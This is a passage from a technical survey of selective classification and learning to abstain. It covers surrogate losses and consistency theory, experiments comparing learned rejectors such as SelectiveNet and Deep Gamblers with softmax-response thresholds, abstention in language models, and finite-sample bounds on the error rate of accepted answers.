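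The design needs only one network and a slightly altered cross-entropy loss, which probably explains its popularity. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) lists later surrogates based on a one-versus-all loss and on broader families of losses, and extensions to several experts. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) still starts from this design, with one extra class per expert.

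Mao's doctoral thesis, *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (posted December 2025), includes a counterexample to it, worked out in the earlier paper by Mao and colleagues. Inputs are uniform on a disc and have one of two labels. One straight line cuts off a region where the two labels are equally likely, and a second separates label 1 from label 2 in the rest of the disc. A linear rejector using the first line and a linear predictor using the second solve this exactly.

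An extra-class model with linear scores f, −f and g rejects where g(x) ≥ |f(x)|. This region is a wedge whose tip lies on the line f(x) = 0, whereas the noisy region has a straight edge. To reproduce a given predictor–rejector pair exactly, the reject score must equal the highest label score minus the rejector's score q(x), and the maximum of several linear functions is generally not linear.

The counterexample requires every linear function to have a weight vector of length 1, which weakens it. Without that restriction, shrinking f towards zero while keeping g fixed leaves the labels unchanged and opens the wedge until its boundary is arbitrarily close to a straight line. In the one-dimensional example above, an extra-class model does even better. With label scores of x − 0.5 and 0.5 − x, a reject score of 5(x − 0.9) + 0.4 rejects exactly the inputs above 0.9. Training on a surrogate may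 not find such scores, but linear models of unrestricted scale can get arbitrarily close to the optimum.

### A separate rejector with many labels

The other design keeps q(x) apart from the label scores. A natural surrogate multiplies an ordinary classification loss ℓ by a factor that grows when the rejector accepts:

ℓ(h, x, y) · exp(α · q(x)) + c · exp(−β · q(x)),

with positive constants α and β. With two labels, suitable constants make losses of this type consistent. Ni, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2019), in *On the Calibration of Multiclass Classification with Rejection*, found that with more labels this usually fails.

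The difficulty is that the rejector and Chow's rule measure risk differently. Let m be the smallest expected value of ℓ at x over all possible label scores. The best q(x) is positive, and the system therefore accepts x, when m is below βc/α, while Chow's rule accepts when the conditional risk is below c. For the two to agree, every input whose largest posterior is exactly 1 − c must have the same m. This always holds with two labels, because one posterior determines the other. With three or more, the remaining probability can be divided among the other labels in many ways, so m may differ between such inputs.

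Take c = 0.3 and let ℓ be the cross-entropy loss, for which m is the entropy of the posteriors.

| Posteriors | Conditional risk | Smallest expected cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70, 0.30, 0, 0 | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| 0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.94 |
| 0.76, 0.08, 0.08, 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.81 |

Under Chow's rule, predicting and rejecting are equally good for the inputs in the top two rows, but no choice of α and β puts both inputs on the border. If α and β are chosen to put the top row's input on the border, the system rejects the input in the bottom row, even though that input's risk is below the cost of rejection.

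Ni and colleagues calculated the limits on β/α for one exponential surrogate. With eight labels and c = 0.2, the ratio must be at least 16.6 to prevent wrong rejections and at most 4 to prevent wrong acceptances, so no ratio prevents both. With two labels, both limits are 4. They left open whether every surrogate for a separate rejector must fail.

They also proved that a simpler method works, which is to train a classifier with cross-entropy and reject when its largest softmax probability is at most 1 − c. If the cross-entropy is within ε of its minimum over all functions, the abstention loss is within √(2ε) of its own minimum. The same trained classifier works for every c, whereas a separate rejector must be retrained for each one. This result proves the reply about rich models, under the same assumption that the model can be any function.

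Mao and colleagues answered the open question by changing ℓ. One choice that works is the mean absolute error, 1 − s(y), where s(y) is the softmax output for the correct label. Its smallest expected value is 1 minus the largest posterior, which is the conditional risk itself. With α = β = 1 the surrogate is

(1 − s(y)) · exp(q(x)) + c · exp(−q(x)),

and the best rejector output is q(x) = ½ · log(c/r(x)), where r(x) is the conditional risk of the best answer. This is positive exactly when r(x) is below c. At c = 0.3, a risk of 0.10 gives q = 0.55 and a risk of 0.52 gives q = −0.28.

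The theory is straightforward, but the mean absolute error is hard to optimise. The same paper proves consistency for two more losses, but one requires the label scores to sum to zero, which doesn't fit the usual softmax networks, and the other isn't convex.

Mao and colleagues therefore also studied training in two stages. A standard loss such as cross-entropy produces the predictor, which then stays fixed while the rejector minimises

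1[h(x) ≠ y] · exp(q(x)) + c · exp(−q(x)).

The obstacle disappears because the predictor's actual errors have replaced the loss ℓ, and their expected value is the conditional risk by definition. The first stage can use cross-entropy again. The drawback is that the predictor's training doesn't take into account which inputs will be rejected, although doing so was the reason for training the predictor and rejector together.

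In *Learning to Help in Multi-Class Settings*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) fix a small predictor on a device and train the rejector together with a larger model on a server, which receives the rejected inputs. Sending an input to the server adds a fixed amount to the loss, plus a penalty if the server is wrong. The best rejector keeps an input on the device when the device's risk is below the fixed amount plus the penalty times the server's risk, so the cost of rejection varies with the input. If the device's predictor were also trained and could be any function, both models would become the Bayes classifier and the rejector would never send anything.

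### Bayes consistency and bounds for a given model class

The results for two labels, for the extra class and for cross-entropy with a threshold all establish Bayes consistency, which means that as the surrogate loss approaches its minimum over all functions, so does the abstention loss. A real model belongs to a restricted class, such as networks of a given size, and may not be able to reach either minimum. Within that class, the function with the lowest surrogate loss may not have the lowest abstention loss.

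A bound specific to a model class compares the trained pair with the best pair in the chosen families. The bounds proved by Mao and colleagues have the form

excess abstention loss + G ≤ Γ(excess surrogate loss + G′),

where each excess is measured from the best value within the families, and Γ is an increasing function that is 0 at 0. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions and Algorithms for Score-Based Multi-Class Abstention*, prove bounds of this kind for the extra-class design.

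The terms G and G′ are called minimizability gaps. Each is the lowest average loss that a single pair from the families can achieve, minus the average loss from choosing the best pair separately for each input. In the one-dimensional example, a linear score with a threshold achieves 0.05 at best, but 0.02 if the score and threshold may change from input to input, so the gap in abstention loss is 0.03. When the families contain all functions, both gaps are zero and the bound implies Bayes consistency. With smaller families, G′ is usually positive and training cannot remove it, so a pair that minimises the surrogate perfectly can still be worse than the best pair available.

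The strength of the bound also depends on the function Γ, which is 2K√t for small t when the surrogate is the mean absolute error with K labels. With 100 labels and no gaps, guaranteeing an abstention loss within 0.01 of the best would require a surrogate loss within 2.5 billionths of its minimum. Such a bound is useful for showing that minimizing the surrogate loss also minimizes the abstention loss, but not for predicting performance.

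Some papers instead prove realizable consistency, which means that if some pair in the families has zero abstention loss, minimising the surrogate finds such a pair. Mao and colleagues proved this for their surrogates and report that earlier extra-class losses lack the property. With a fixed positive rejection cost, however, zero loss requires making no errors and rejecting nothing, so the property concerns problems where a reject option is unnecessary.

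Bayes consistency and bounds for a model class limit how far the trained model's abstention loss exceeds a best achievable loss. They don't give the model's error rate, because that best loss is unknown and the abstention loss combines errors with rejections. At c = 0.15, an average loss of 0.10 could mean 10% errors and no rejections, or no errors and two thirds of the inputs rejected. An upper limit on selective risk requires a different kind of theorem, based on counting errors in a finite sample.

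### What the experiments found

Cortes and colleagues compared their predictor–rejector pair with the single-score method of Bartlett and Wegkamp on seven small two-label datasets. Both methods used polynomial and Gaussian kernels, which allow curved boundaries. The table gives results at c = 0.25.

| Dataset | Loss, single score | Loss, pair | Rejected, single score | Rejected, pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
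| cod | 0.176 | 0.098 | 18.6% | 2.4% |
| skin | 0.158 | 0.043 | 9.3% | 5.2% |
| banknote | 0.061 | 0.030 | 6.6% | 3.6% |
| haberman | 0.261 | 0.211 | 87.5% | 43.9% |
| pima | 0.241 | 0.171 | 5.5% | 70.0% |
| australian | 0.115 | 0.111 | 13.6% | 17.2% |
| liver | 0.236 | 0.248 | 39.7% | 98.0% |

The pair had the lower loss on six datasets, and the difference was significant at the 1% level on all of these except australian. On skin the loss fell by almost three quarters. Rejecting every input would give a loss of 0.25. The single-score method did worse than that on haberman, and the pair did hardly better on liver. The pima figures contain a mistake, since rejecting 70% of inputs adds 0.175 to the loss, which is already more than the total reported.

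Cortes and colleagues also adjusted the single-score threshold until both methods rejected the same share of inputs, and reported much lower errors for the pair. That comparison overstates the gap because it divides the two methods' errors by different totals. In nearly every row, the pair's losses are consistent with its errors only if those are a share of all inputs. The adjusted single-score error on liver is 29.2% with 98% rejected, which can only be a share of accepted inputs. The selective risk on haberman, which counts errors as a share of accepted inputs, is about 18% for the pair and 25% for the single score, while the published figures are 10% and 25%. The pair still does better, but the single-score loss was designed to locate the threshold and doesn't estimate posteriors elsewhere, so the experiment doesn't show how the pair compares with a good probability model.

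Ni and colleagues made that comparison with small neural networks and more than two labels. On artificial data with eight classes and c = 0.2, a separate rejector rejected nothing under one of the two conflicting settings of β and 23% of inputs under the other. Cross-entropy with a threshold rejected 28% and came closest to the best possible loss. On five real datasets, it matched or beat the other methods. On yeast, a dataset with ten classes and 1,000 training examples, the separate rejectors rejected every test input even at c = 0.4, where the cross-entropy classifier answered some and got 76.6% of those right. These results are evidence against the surrogates that Ni and colleagues had shown to be inconsistent, but weaker evidence about the later ones that avoid the obstacle.

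Mao and colleagues tested the later losses on three sets of small images: SVHN (house numbers), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (photographs of 10 and 100 kinds of object). They compared these losses with the extra-class loss of Mozannar and Sontag and with a variant by Cao and colleagues (2022), which replaces cross-entropy with a generalised form closer to the mean absolute error. The table shows the average abstention loss over three runs.

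| Dataset | Cost of rejecting everything | Extra class, cross-entropy | Extra class, generalised | Pair, trained together | Pair, two stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 3% | 1.61% | 2.16% | 2.22% | 0.94% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 4.48% | 3.62% | 3.64% | 3.31% |
| CIFAR-100 | 15% | 10.40% | 14.99% | 14.99% | 9.23% |

The two-stage method performed best on every dataset. On CIFAR-100, the jointly trained pair and the generalised extra-class loss did no better than rejecting everything, which fits the known difficulty of optimising the mean absolute error. Which of the two extra-class losses performs better depends on the dataset. *Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions and Algorithms for Score-Based Multi-Class Abstention*, by the same three researchers, also reports that the relative performance of such losses varies with the data.

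The winning predictor was trained with ordinary cross-entropy, with no option to reject, so the result is evidence for learning a rejector but against training it together with the predictor using these losses. The evidence for the learned rejector is incomplete because the comparison omits a threshold on the same predictor's softmax response. Mao and colleagues left that baseline out, citing Cao and colleagues' finding that it was inferior to extra-class losses. But softmax response was hard to beat in the benchmark by Pugnana and colleagues, which also included jointly trained networks such as SelectiveNet.

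## Neural networks trained to abstain

Mao and colleagues left out a comparison with softmax response, but others have made one in some detail for image classifiers, covering three methods that train a deep network and its rejector together: SelectiveNet, Deep Gamblers and Self-Adaptive Training. The papers that introduced these methods each reported strong results on standard image datasets. Later experiments found that most of the advantage came from better classifiers, and that the learned rejectors usually ranked inputs worse than softmax response did.

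### SelectiveNet

*SelectiveNet* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2019) motivates joint training by analogy with an exam. The exam has one question on each of ten topics, and students choose five to answer. A student who studies only the five easiest topics should do better than one who studies all ten. Similarly, a network that has to answer only 70% of its inputs could specialise in those. The analogy assumes that study time is limited, much as the theoretical case for a separate rejector assumes a model with limited capacity. A deep network that can fit every training image may not have that limit.

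SelectiveNet has a shared body, which turns an input into a list of features, and three small output parts called heads. The prediction head outputs class probabilities. The selection head outputs a number g(x) between 0 and 1, and the system answers when g(x) is high enough. The auxiliary head also predicts the class, but only during training. For a target acceptance rate A, the training loss is

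½ · [Σ g(xᵢ)ℓᵢ / Σ g(xᵢ) + 32 · max(0, A − ḡ)²] + ½ · (average of ℓᵢ′),

where ℓᵢ is the cross-entropy loss of the prediction head on example i, ℓᵢ′ is that of the auxiliary head, and ḡ is the average of g. The fraction is the selective risk, with g as a weight on each example, and the squared term penalises accepting too few.

Suppose four images have losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 3.0, and the target coverage is 80%. Accepting all four gives a selective risk of 0.90 and no penalty. Rejecting the last one gives a selective risk of 0.20 and a penalty of 0.08, for a total of 0.28. Accepting only the easiest image lowers the selective risk to 0.10 but raises the penalty to 9.68. Meanwhile, the auxiliary head trains on every image, including those the network rejects. Geifman and El-Yaniv argue that without it, the network would focus on a subset of the training images before it had learned good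 features, and would overfit to the wrong subset.

Because the target acceptance rate A appears in the loss, each target needs its own network, and even then the network misses its target. SelectiveNet, trained to accept 70% of images, accepted 77.3% of the CIFAR-10 test set. Softmax response accepted 60.2% when Geifman and El-Yaniv set its threshold for the same target on the training images. Setting the threshold on held-out images corrects both errors and needs only the scores, not labels. With 5,000 held-out images, Geifman and El-Yaniv's bound puts the true acceptance rate within 1.9 percentage points of the target with 95% probability.

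### Deep Gamblers

Ziyin and colleagues published Deep Gamblers in 2019. It adds an abstention class to the K ordinary ones and prices it like a bet. A gambler has one unit of money and K horses to choose from. The gambler stakes a share s(y) on each horse y and keeps the share s(reject). The winning horse pays o times its stake, so if y wins, the gambler ends up with o · s(y) + s(reject). Someone who wants the money to grow as fast as possible over many races should maximise the expected logarithm of this amount. Dividing by o changes the logarithm only by a constant, which leads to the training loss

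−log(s(y) + s(reject)/o).

The payoff o has to lie between 1 and K. If o is 1 or less, betting never beats keeping the money. If o is above K, spreading the money over all the horses beats keeping any of it.

Suppose the payoff o is between 1 and 2, and let c = 1 − 1/o. If the largest posterior is at most 1 − c, the best output puts everything on rejection, so s(reject) = 1. Otherwise s(reject) = r(x)/c, where r(x) is the conditional risk of the best answer, and the rest goes on the most likely label. The payoff therefore has the same role as the rejection cost in Chow's rule. With o = 10/7, and so c = 0.3, an input whose largest posterior is 0.90 gets a reject output of 0.33. Inputs with largest posteriors of 0.48 and 0.28 both get 1.

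An ideal reject output thus ranks inputs by risk only up to the threshold and treats all riskier inputs alike, whereas the largest posterior ranks those too. In this ideal case, the extra output adds nothing to softmax response. Abstention tracks difficulty at the minimum of the loss. Pugnana and colleagues object that o stays fixed throughout training, so nothing explicitly steers abstention towards difficult examples, but this objection can only concern how training reaches that minimum.

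### Self-Adaptive Training

Huang, Zhang and Zhang (2020), in *Self-Adaptive Training*, started from the problem of wrong labels. When only 60% of the CIFAR-10 training data were clean, a network's predictions on the training images matched the true labels up to 80% of the time before it began to memorise the errors. The predictions could therefore help correct the labels.

In their method each example has a target t, a set of class weights that starts with all its weight on the given label. After the first 60 passes through the data, every further pass updates it:

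new t = 0.9 · old t + 0.1 · current prediction.

The version with rejection adds an abstention class and minimises

−t(y) · log s(y) − (1 − t(y)) · log s(reject),

where t(y) is the target's remaining weight on the given label. At first t(y) is 1 and the loss is ordinary cross-entropy. If the network keeps giving the label a probability of only 0.2, t(y) falls to 0.48 after ten updates and to 0.30 after twenty, so most of the weight moves to abstention. An easy example, with a probability near 1, stays where it was. The extra-class loss of Mozannar and Sontag instead puts the same weight, 1 − c, on rejection for every example.

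Deep Gamblers and Self-Adaptive Training both set the threshold on the abstention output after training, so unlike SelectiveNet, they can use one network for every acceptance rate.

### Results on CIFAR-10

In the original experiments, SelectiveNet misclassified 2.43% of accepted CIFAR-10 images at 90% acceptance, against 2.89% for softmax response. At 80% acceptance the figures were 0.86% and 1.05%, and at 70% they were 0.32% and 0.42%. The difference at 70% is a relative reduction of about a quarter, but amounts to seven of the 7,000 accepted images. Huang and colleagues later reported relative improvements of up to 50% over the best earlier methods on two datasets.

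Feng, Ahmed and colleagues (2023) reran all three methods in *Towards Better Selective Classification*. The table gives their error rates on accepted CIFAR-10 images. Each method used its own rejector, and the plain network used softmax response.

| Acceptance rate | Plain network | SelectiveNet | Deep Gamblers | Self-Adaptive Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.61% | 6.47% | 6.08% | 5.91% |
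| 90% | 2.63% | 2.49% | 2.27% | 2.18% |
| 80% | 0.99% | 0.86% | 0.81% | 0.69% |
| 70% | 0.55% | 0.42% | 0.30% | 0.27% |

SelectiveNet's error at 70% acceptance in this rerun, 0.42%, equals the figure for softmax response in the original experiments. Two laboratories' versions of the same method therefore differ as much as the two methods do. The four networks rank in the same order in every row, including the top one, where nothing is rejected, which hints at a difference between the classifiers themselves.

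### Replacing the learned rejector

Feng and colleagues tested this by discarding each trained network's learned rejector and ranking the inputs by softmax response instead. For SelectiveNet, they ignored the selection head. For the other two methods, they dropped the abstention output and recomputed the probabilities over the ordinary classes. The classifier stayed the same, so any change in error came from the ranking.

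Their main test used ImageNet100, a set of photographs of 100 kinds of object. With no rejection, a plain classifier was right on 85.68% of images, SelectiveNet on 86.23%, Self-Adaptive Training on 86.40% and Deep Gamblers on 86.51%. The table gives the errors on accepted images, averaged over three runs. In the last three columns, the first number is for the method's own rejector and the second is for softmax response on the same network.

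| Acceptance rate | Plain network, softmax response | SelectiveNet | Deep Gamblers | Self-Adaptive Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8.96% | 9.44 → 7.89% | 8.42 → 8.11% | 8.80 → 8.04% |
| 80% | 4.99% | 6.00 → 4.47% | 5.21 → 4.52% | 5.20 → 4.46% |
| 70% | 2.83% | 3.38 → 2.21% | 3.30 → 2.58% | 2.71 → 2.33% |
| 50% | 1.08% | 1.05 → 0.85% | 1.55 → 1.31% | 1.18 → 0.88% |
| 30% | 0.60% | 1.04 → 0.64% | 1.09 → 0.96% | 0.67 → 0.59% |
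| 10% | 0.20% | 99.00 → 99.00% | 0.80 → 0.53% | 0.32 → 0.12% |

Softmax response did better in every comparison except the one for SelectiveNet at 10% acceptance, where the network had failed altogether, with the 99% error expected from guessing among 100 classes. Feng and colleagues suspect that SelectiveNet learns very little at such a low target because it can give almost every training image a weight near zero with little penalty.

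On other datasets, the size of the gain depended on the acceptance rate. These are the errors of Self-Adaptive Training before and after the change. Stanford Cars has 196 classes and Food101 has 101.

| Dataset | 90% accepted | 70% accepted | 50% accepted | 30% accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Cars | 32.34 → 32.04% | 21.34 → 20.70% | 11.59 → 10.25% | 4.56 → 3.54% |
| Food101 | 11.87 → 10.84% | 4.89 → 3.52% | 1.38 → 1.06% | 0.48 → 0.32% |
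| ImageNet100 | 8.80 → 8.04% | 2.71 → 2.33% | 1.18 → 0.88% | 0.67 → 0.59% |

When the network accepted 70% of inputs, the change removed 28% of the errors on Food101 but only 3% on Stanford Cars, where the gain became substantial only at lower acceptance rates. The Stanford Cars result also held for two other network designs.

The exception is CIFAR-10, where Deep Gamblers' own rejector beat softmax response at five of the six acceptance rates below 100%. At 70% acceptance, the rejector's error was 0.30% and softmax response's was 0.43%, a difference of about nine images. The reported spread of zero suggests a single run. This is weak evidence for the learned rejector, though it does show that softmax response isn't always better.

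### Better classifier or better rejector?

Feng and colleagues concluded that the three methods had done well earlier because of better classifiers, not because of their rejectors. The ImageNet100 results at 80% acceptance separate the two effects. A plain classifier with softmax response errs on 4.99% of accepted images. The specially trained classifiers, also with softmax response, err on 4.46% to 4.52%. Using the learned rejectors instead of softmax response raises their error by 0.7 to 1.5 points, to between 5.20% and 6.00%, so all three complete methods do worse than the plain classifier.

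The gain sometimes outweighs the loss. At 90% acceptance, Deep Gamblers and Self-Adaptive Training still beat the plain network when they use their own rejectors. Someone who tested only the complete methods at that rate would see an improvement and could easily credit the rejector.

The special training seems to have improved the ranking by softmax response as well as accuracy. Without rejection, the three networks made 4% to 6% fewer errors than the plain one. At 80% acceptance, with softmax response used for all of them, they made 9% to 11% fewer. The evidence against the rejectors is firmer than the evidence for the classifiers, because each swap compares two rankings on the same network, while the accuracy gains are under one percentage point and, for Deep Gamblers, come with a spread of half a point over three runs.

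The rejector may still have been useful during training. Salem, Ahmed and colleagues (2022) point out in *Gumbel-Softmax Selective Networks* that SelectiveNet doesn't reject anything while it trains, because g(x) only gives some examples less weight than others. Their alternative randomly accepts or rejects each example in a way that still allows gradient training. On ImageNet100, it raised accuracy on accepted images from 92.6% to 93.3% at 80% acceptance and made little difference at 60% or below. They didn't try softmax response on either network, so the source of that gain is unclear too.

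Feng and colleagues attribute the poor rankings to the rejector's separate parameters, which can fail to generalise even when the classifier generalises well. They show images that SelectiveNet accepted despite low class probabilities and a wrong answer, and others that it rejected despite a confident, correct answer. The rejector may also have too few mistakes to learn from, since it is trained on the same images as the classifier, whereas Franc and colleagues learn their scores from new images.

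In a further experiment, Feng and colleagues improved the classifier by adding a small term to the Self-Adaptive Training loss to reward confident predictions. On Stanford Cars, this cut the error without rejection from 37.7% to 32.5%. At 70% acceptance, replacing the rejector had lowered the error from 21.3% to 20.7%, and the new term lowered it much further, to 15.8%. With both changes, the error on the full 1,000-class ImageNet dataset fell from 18.1% to 16.8% at 80% acceptance.

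### The benchmark of 18 methods

In their benchmark, Pugnana and colleagues tested these methods on a much wider range of data, with 20 image datasets and 24 tabular ones. They split each dataset into 60% for training, 10% for setting thresholds, 10% for validation and 20% for testing. They tuned each method with up to 20 trials and compared error rates at seven target acceptance rates from 70% to 99%.

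An ensemble of ten networks, ranked by their average softmax response, came first at every acceptance rate but took roughly ten times as much compute to train as one network. At each rate, at least nine other methods were statistically indistinguishable from the ensemble, and a single network with softmax response was never significantly worse. Deep Gamblers was significantly worse, and it did especially badly on tasks with two labels. Lowering the acceptance rate from 99% to 70% reduced its relative error by 8%, compared with 26% for softmax response.

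The benchmark included SelectiveNet and Self-Adaptive Training, each with its own rejector and with softmax response. SelectiveNet with its own selection head was significantly worse than the leaders at one or more acceptance rates, but SelectiveNet with softmax response was not, which agrees with Feng and colleagues. Self-Adaptive Training stayed among the leaders either way, so its learned rejector did no clear harm on this broader collection of datasets. Each method was trained only once per dataset, and the statistical tests account for chance in the test data but not for differences between training runs, so the exact order of closely matched methods means little.

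Pugnana and colleagues also checked how often each method accepted fewer inputs than its target. This happened in 43.5% to 60.1% of cases on two-label datasets, depending on the method, and in about 25% to 50% on datasets with more labels. Even a sound procedure would fall short about half the time, because a threshold set on a held-out sample is slightly too high about as often as it is slightly too low. Most shortfalls were small. When shortfalls of up to two percentage points were allowed, four methods, including softmax response and Self-Adaptive Training with softmax response, always met their target on the datasets with more than two labels.

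The methods differed more in which inputs they rejected. On seven two-label datasets where the rarer class made up no more than a quarter of the examples, most methods rejected that class disproportionately. At 70% acceptance, 11 of the 18 methods reduced the rarer class's share of accepted inputs to less than half its original share, and SelectiveNet reduced it to 37.5% of the original. Only two methods, both built to protect the ranking between the two classes, avoided the problem. When the test images consisted of random pixels, no method rejected all of them on every dataset.

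### Language models that say "I don't know"

Language models can also learn to abstain. In TruthRL, a reinforcement-learning method, a model gets a reward of +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and an intermediate reward for saying that it doesn't know. In October 2026, Zhang, Wang and colleagues asked whether such training improves the decision to abstain or only the answers (*Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*). They compared TruthRL with confidence thresholds on the same model before TruthRL training, at the same acceptance rate.

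Their comparison rests on an identity. Let e be the starting model's error rate when it answers everything, and A the acceptance rate. Then

selective risk = e/A − G₁ − G₂ · (1 − A)/A,

where G₁ is the net number of answers that training corrected, as a share of the questions answered, and G₂ is the share of withheld questions that the starting model had got wrong. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong. It withholds 40 answers, 30 of them wrong, which leaves 10 errors among 60 answers, or 17%. If training also corrects three of those errors, the risk falls to 7/60, or 12%, although the decisions to abstain are no better.

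The table gives averages over three models and three sets of factual questions, with an abstention reward of 0 for TruthRL.

| Method | Withheld questions the starting model got wrong (G₂) | Net gain in answers (G₁) |
|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability of the answer | 59.5% | 0 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 74.8% | 0 |
| Semantic entropy | 84.6% | 0 |
| TruthRL | 84.3% | 5.1% |

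(Zhang and colleagues attribute gains of up to 0.04% for the thresholds to small variations between runs, and the table shows them as 0.) Semantic entropy draws ten extra answers to each question, groups those that mean the same and measures how widely they are spread across the groups. It worked as well as TruthRL for choosing which answers to withhold, so TruthRL's remaining advantage came from better answers. Feng and colleagues had found the same pattern in image classifiers. However, semantic entropy needs the ten extra answers, while TruthRL decides whether to abstain while answering. TruthRL's decisions were much better than those of a threshold on the average log-probability, which needs the least computation of the thresholds.

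Zhang and colleagues then trained the same starting models for accuracy alone and set a threshold on a separate confidence score. The score came from a probe, a logistic regression that predicts from the model's internal activations whether its answer is correct. At TruthRL's acceptance rates, this combination had a lower risk than TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons, and its risk was 1.5 percentage points lower on average. The whole advantage came from one model, Qwen3-8B, where it was 5.1 points; on the other two, TruthRL was ahead by an average of 0.3 points. The result shows that training for accuracy and setting the threshold separately can match training to abstain, and sometimes beat it, at least for models of seven or eight billion parameters on short factual questions. The same combination beat two other methods of abstention training by 8.1 and 9.4 points.

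Changing the reward for abstaining also usually had little effect on how often the trained models answered. With rewards of +1 for a correct answer, ρ for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, the best policy is Chow's rule, which is to answer when the probability of being right is above (1 + ρ)/2. For ρ equal to −0.5, 0 and 0.5, the thresholds are 25%, 50% and 75%. In eight of the nine combinations of model and question set, the acceptance rates under these three rewards differed by less than five percentage points. Chow's rule would have produced larger differences unless nearly all of a model's answers were either very likely to be right or very likely to be wrong. An operator can change the acceptance rate by moving a threshold, but can't reliably do so by retraining with a different reward.

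### A learned rejector for graphs

Some researchers still favour learned abstention. In *AbstainGNN*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) classify graphs, such as molecules with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. Their predictor is a graph neural network, in which each node repeatedly combines its own features with those of its neighbours. They first train it with cross-entropy, then add a loss term that pulls the internal representations of graphs from the same class closer together. A second graph network, the rejector, learns to predict whether the predictor's answer is correct.

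On five datasets of 188 to 5,000 graphs each, AbstainGNN matched or beat softmax response on a plain graph network at every acceptance rate tested. At 80% acceptance, the error fell from 22.0% to 19.9% on a dataset of film collaborations and from 14.6% to 13.9% on a dataset of scientific collaborations.

Lin and colleagues didn't try softmax response on their own trained predictor, which would have helped show whether the gain came from the predictor or the rejector. On the film data, much of it seems to have come from the predictor, because the gap was 2.5 points at 95% acceptance, where little is rejected, and only 0.2 points at 50%. On the scientific collaborations, the gap grew from 0.8 to 1.4 points over the same range, so the rejector may have contributed more there. The test sets are also small, and the paper describes a search over several settings without mentioning a separate validation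 set. If the search used the test graphs, the reported errors are too low.

One of Lin and colleagues' variants gives clearer evidence that their rejector needs to use the connections between nodes. When they replaced the graph rejector with an ordinary network that ignored those connections, the error on the film data at 80% acceptance rose from 19.9% to 24.6%, which is worse than plain softmax response.

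### When a learned rejector could add information

A learned rejector can improve on softmax response only where the class probabilities rank inputs incorrectly, or where there are no class probabilities, as in networks that predict a number. On California house prices, Salem and colleagues' learned rejector reduced the average error from about $45,000 with no rejection to $32,000 when it accepted half the inputs.

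When a confidence score exists, the rejector needs evidence that the score leaves out. The average log-probability of a language model's answer predicted its errors poorly, while repeated sampling and a probe of the model's activations both did better. But access to the activations isn't enough. SelectiveNet's selection head receives the same features as its prediction head, yet it ranked images worse than the class probabilities did.

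The rejector also has to be trained on enough of the finished classifier's mistakes. Zhang and colleagues fitted their probe after training the model, using labels for whether its answers were right. Training for accuracy often weakened the model's own confidence signals, but refitting the probe largely compensated for this. As with SELE and loss regression, the labelled examples this requires could instead have been used to train the classifier. A learned rejector is therefore most likely to help when the classifier can't use those examples, or when labels for its mistakes are cheap to collect after deployment.

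## Guaranteeing the error rate of accepted answers

Even when a score ranks inputs well, a threshold chosen to keep the error rate within a limit on held-out data can let through too many errors on new data. Suppose a hospital tolerates an error rate of at most 5% on the answers it uses. The obvious method is to lower the threshold on a held-out set for as long as the error rate among accepted cases stays within 5%. Zhou and Wang (2026) tried this in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, using simulated data with 200 held-out cases. The error rate on new data exceeded the limit in 49% to 73% of trials, depending on how common errors were overall. A sample error rate can easily fall below the true rate by luck, and searching for the lowest acceptable threshold favours thresholds where it has.

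### What the guarantee promises

A proper guarantee has two numbers, a limit λ on the selective risk and a small failure probability δ:

with probability at least 1 − δ, selective risk ≤ λ.

The probability refers to the draw of the held-out set. If many hospitals each collected their own held-out set and used δ = 0.05, then in the long run at least 95% of them would have a true selective risk within the limit, and the rest would exceed it without knowing. The held-out cases and the future inputs must be independent draws from the same population, so the guarantee no longer holds if that population changes.

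*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) studies a weaker guarantee that keeps the chance that an accepted answer is wrong below the limit only on average over held-out sets. The selective risk may be well above the limit for some held-out sets if it is low enough for others to bring the average down.

Neither guarantee covers the acceptance rate, so a system that rejects everything always satisfies them. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) adds a minimum acceptance rate to the guarantee, and its algorithm reports failure if no setting passes both tests.

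### The bound for a single threshold

Fix a threshold before looking at the held-out labels, and suppose the classifier accepts m held-out cases and gets k of them wrong. Each accepted case is then like a toss of a biased coin that comes up "wrong" with a probability equal to the selective risk. The upper bound is the value b that solves

Σ C(m, j) · bʲ · (1 − b)ᵐ⁻ʲ = δ, summed over j from 0 to k,

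where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases out of m. The left side is the probability of k or fewer errors if the true rate is b. Any higher rate would make so few errors even less likely. Statisticians call this the Clopper–Pearson bound, and software can compute it as the 1 − δ quantile of a Beta(k + 1, m − k) distribution, the form that *ShiftGuard* (2026) uses.

With 10 errors in 1,000 accepted cases and δ = 0.05, the observed error rate is 1% and the bound is about 1.7%. If the true rate were 1.7%, the expected number of errors would be 17, but about one sample in twenty would still contain 10 or fewer.

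| Errors among accepted held-out cases | Observed error rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 100 in 10,000 | 1% | 1.2% |
| 10 in 1,000 | 1% | 1.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 4.7% |
| 0 in 100 | 0% | 3.0% |
| 0 in 20 | 0% | 13.9% |

The bound cannot certify an error limit λ with fewer than ln(1/δ)/ln(1/(1 − λ)) accepted cases, even if the classifier gets all of them right. For a limit of 1% at δ = 0.05, the minimum is 299 cases.

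Looser bounds need far more error-free cases. Hoeffding's inequality, a common general-purpose bound, does not account for error counts varying less when errors are rare. Zhou and Wang calculated that in their setting, with δ = 0.1 and 200 candidate thresholds, a 10% limit on the error rate requires about 380 error-free cases under Hoeffding's inequality and 73 under the binomial bound. In one simulation with 200 held-out cases and the same limit, the system accepted 54.5% of inputs on average under the binomial bound and none under Hoeffding's inequality.

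### Searching for a threshold

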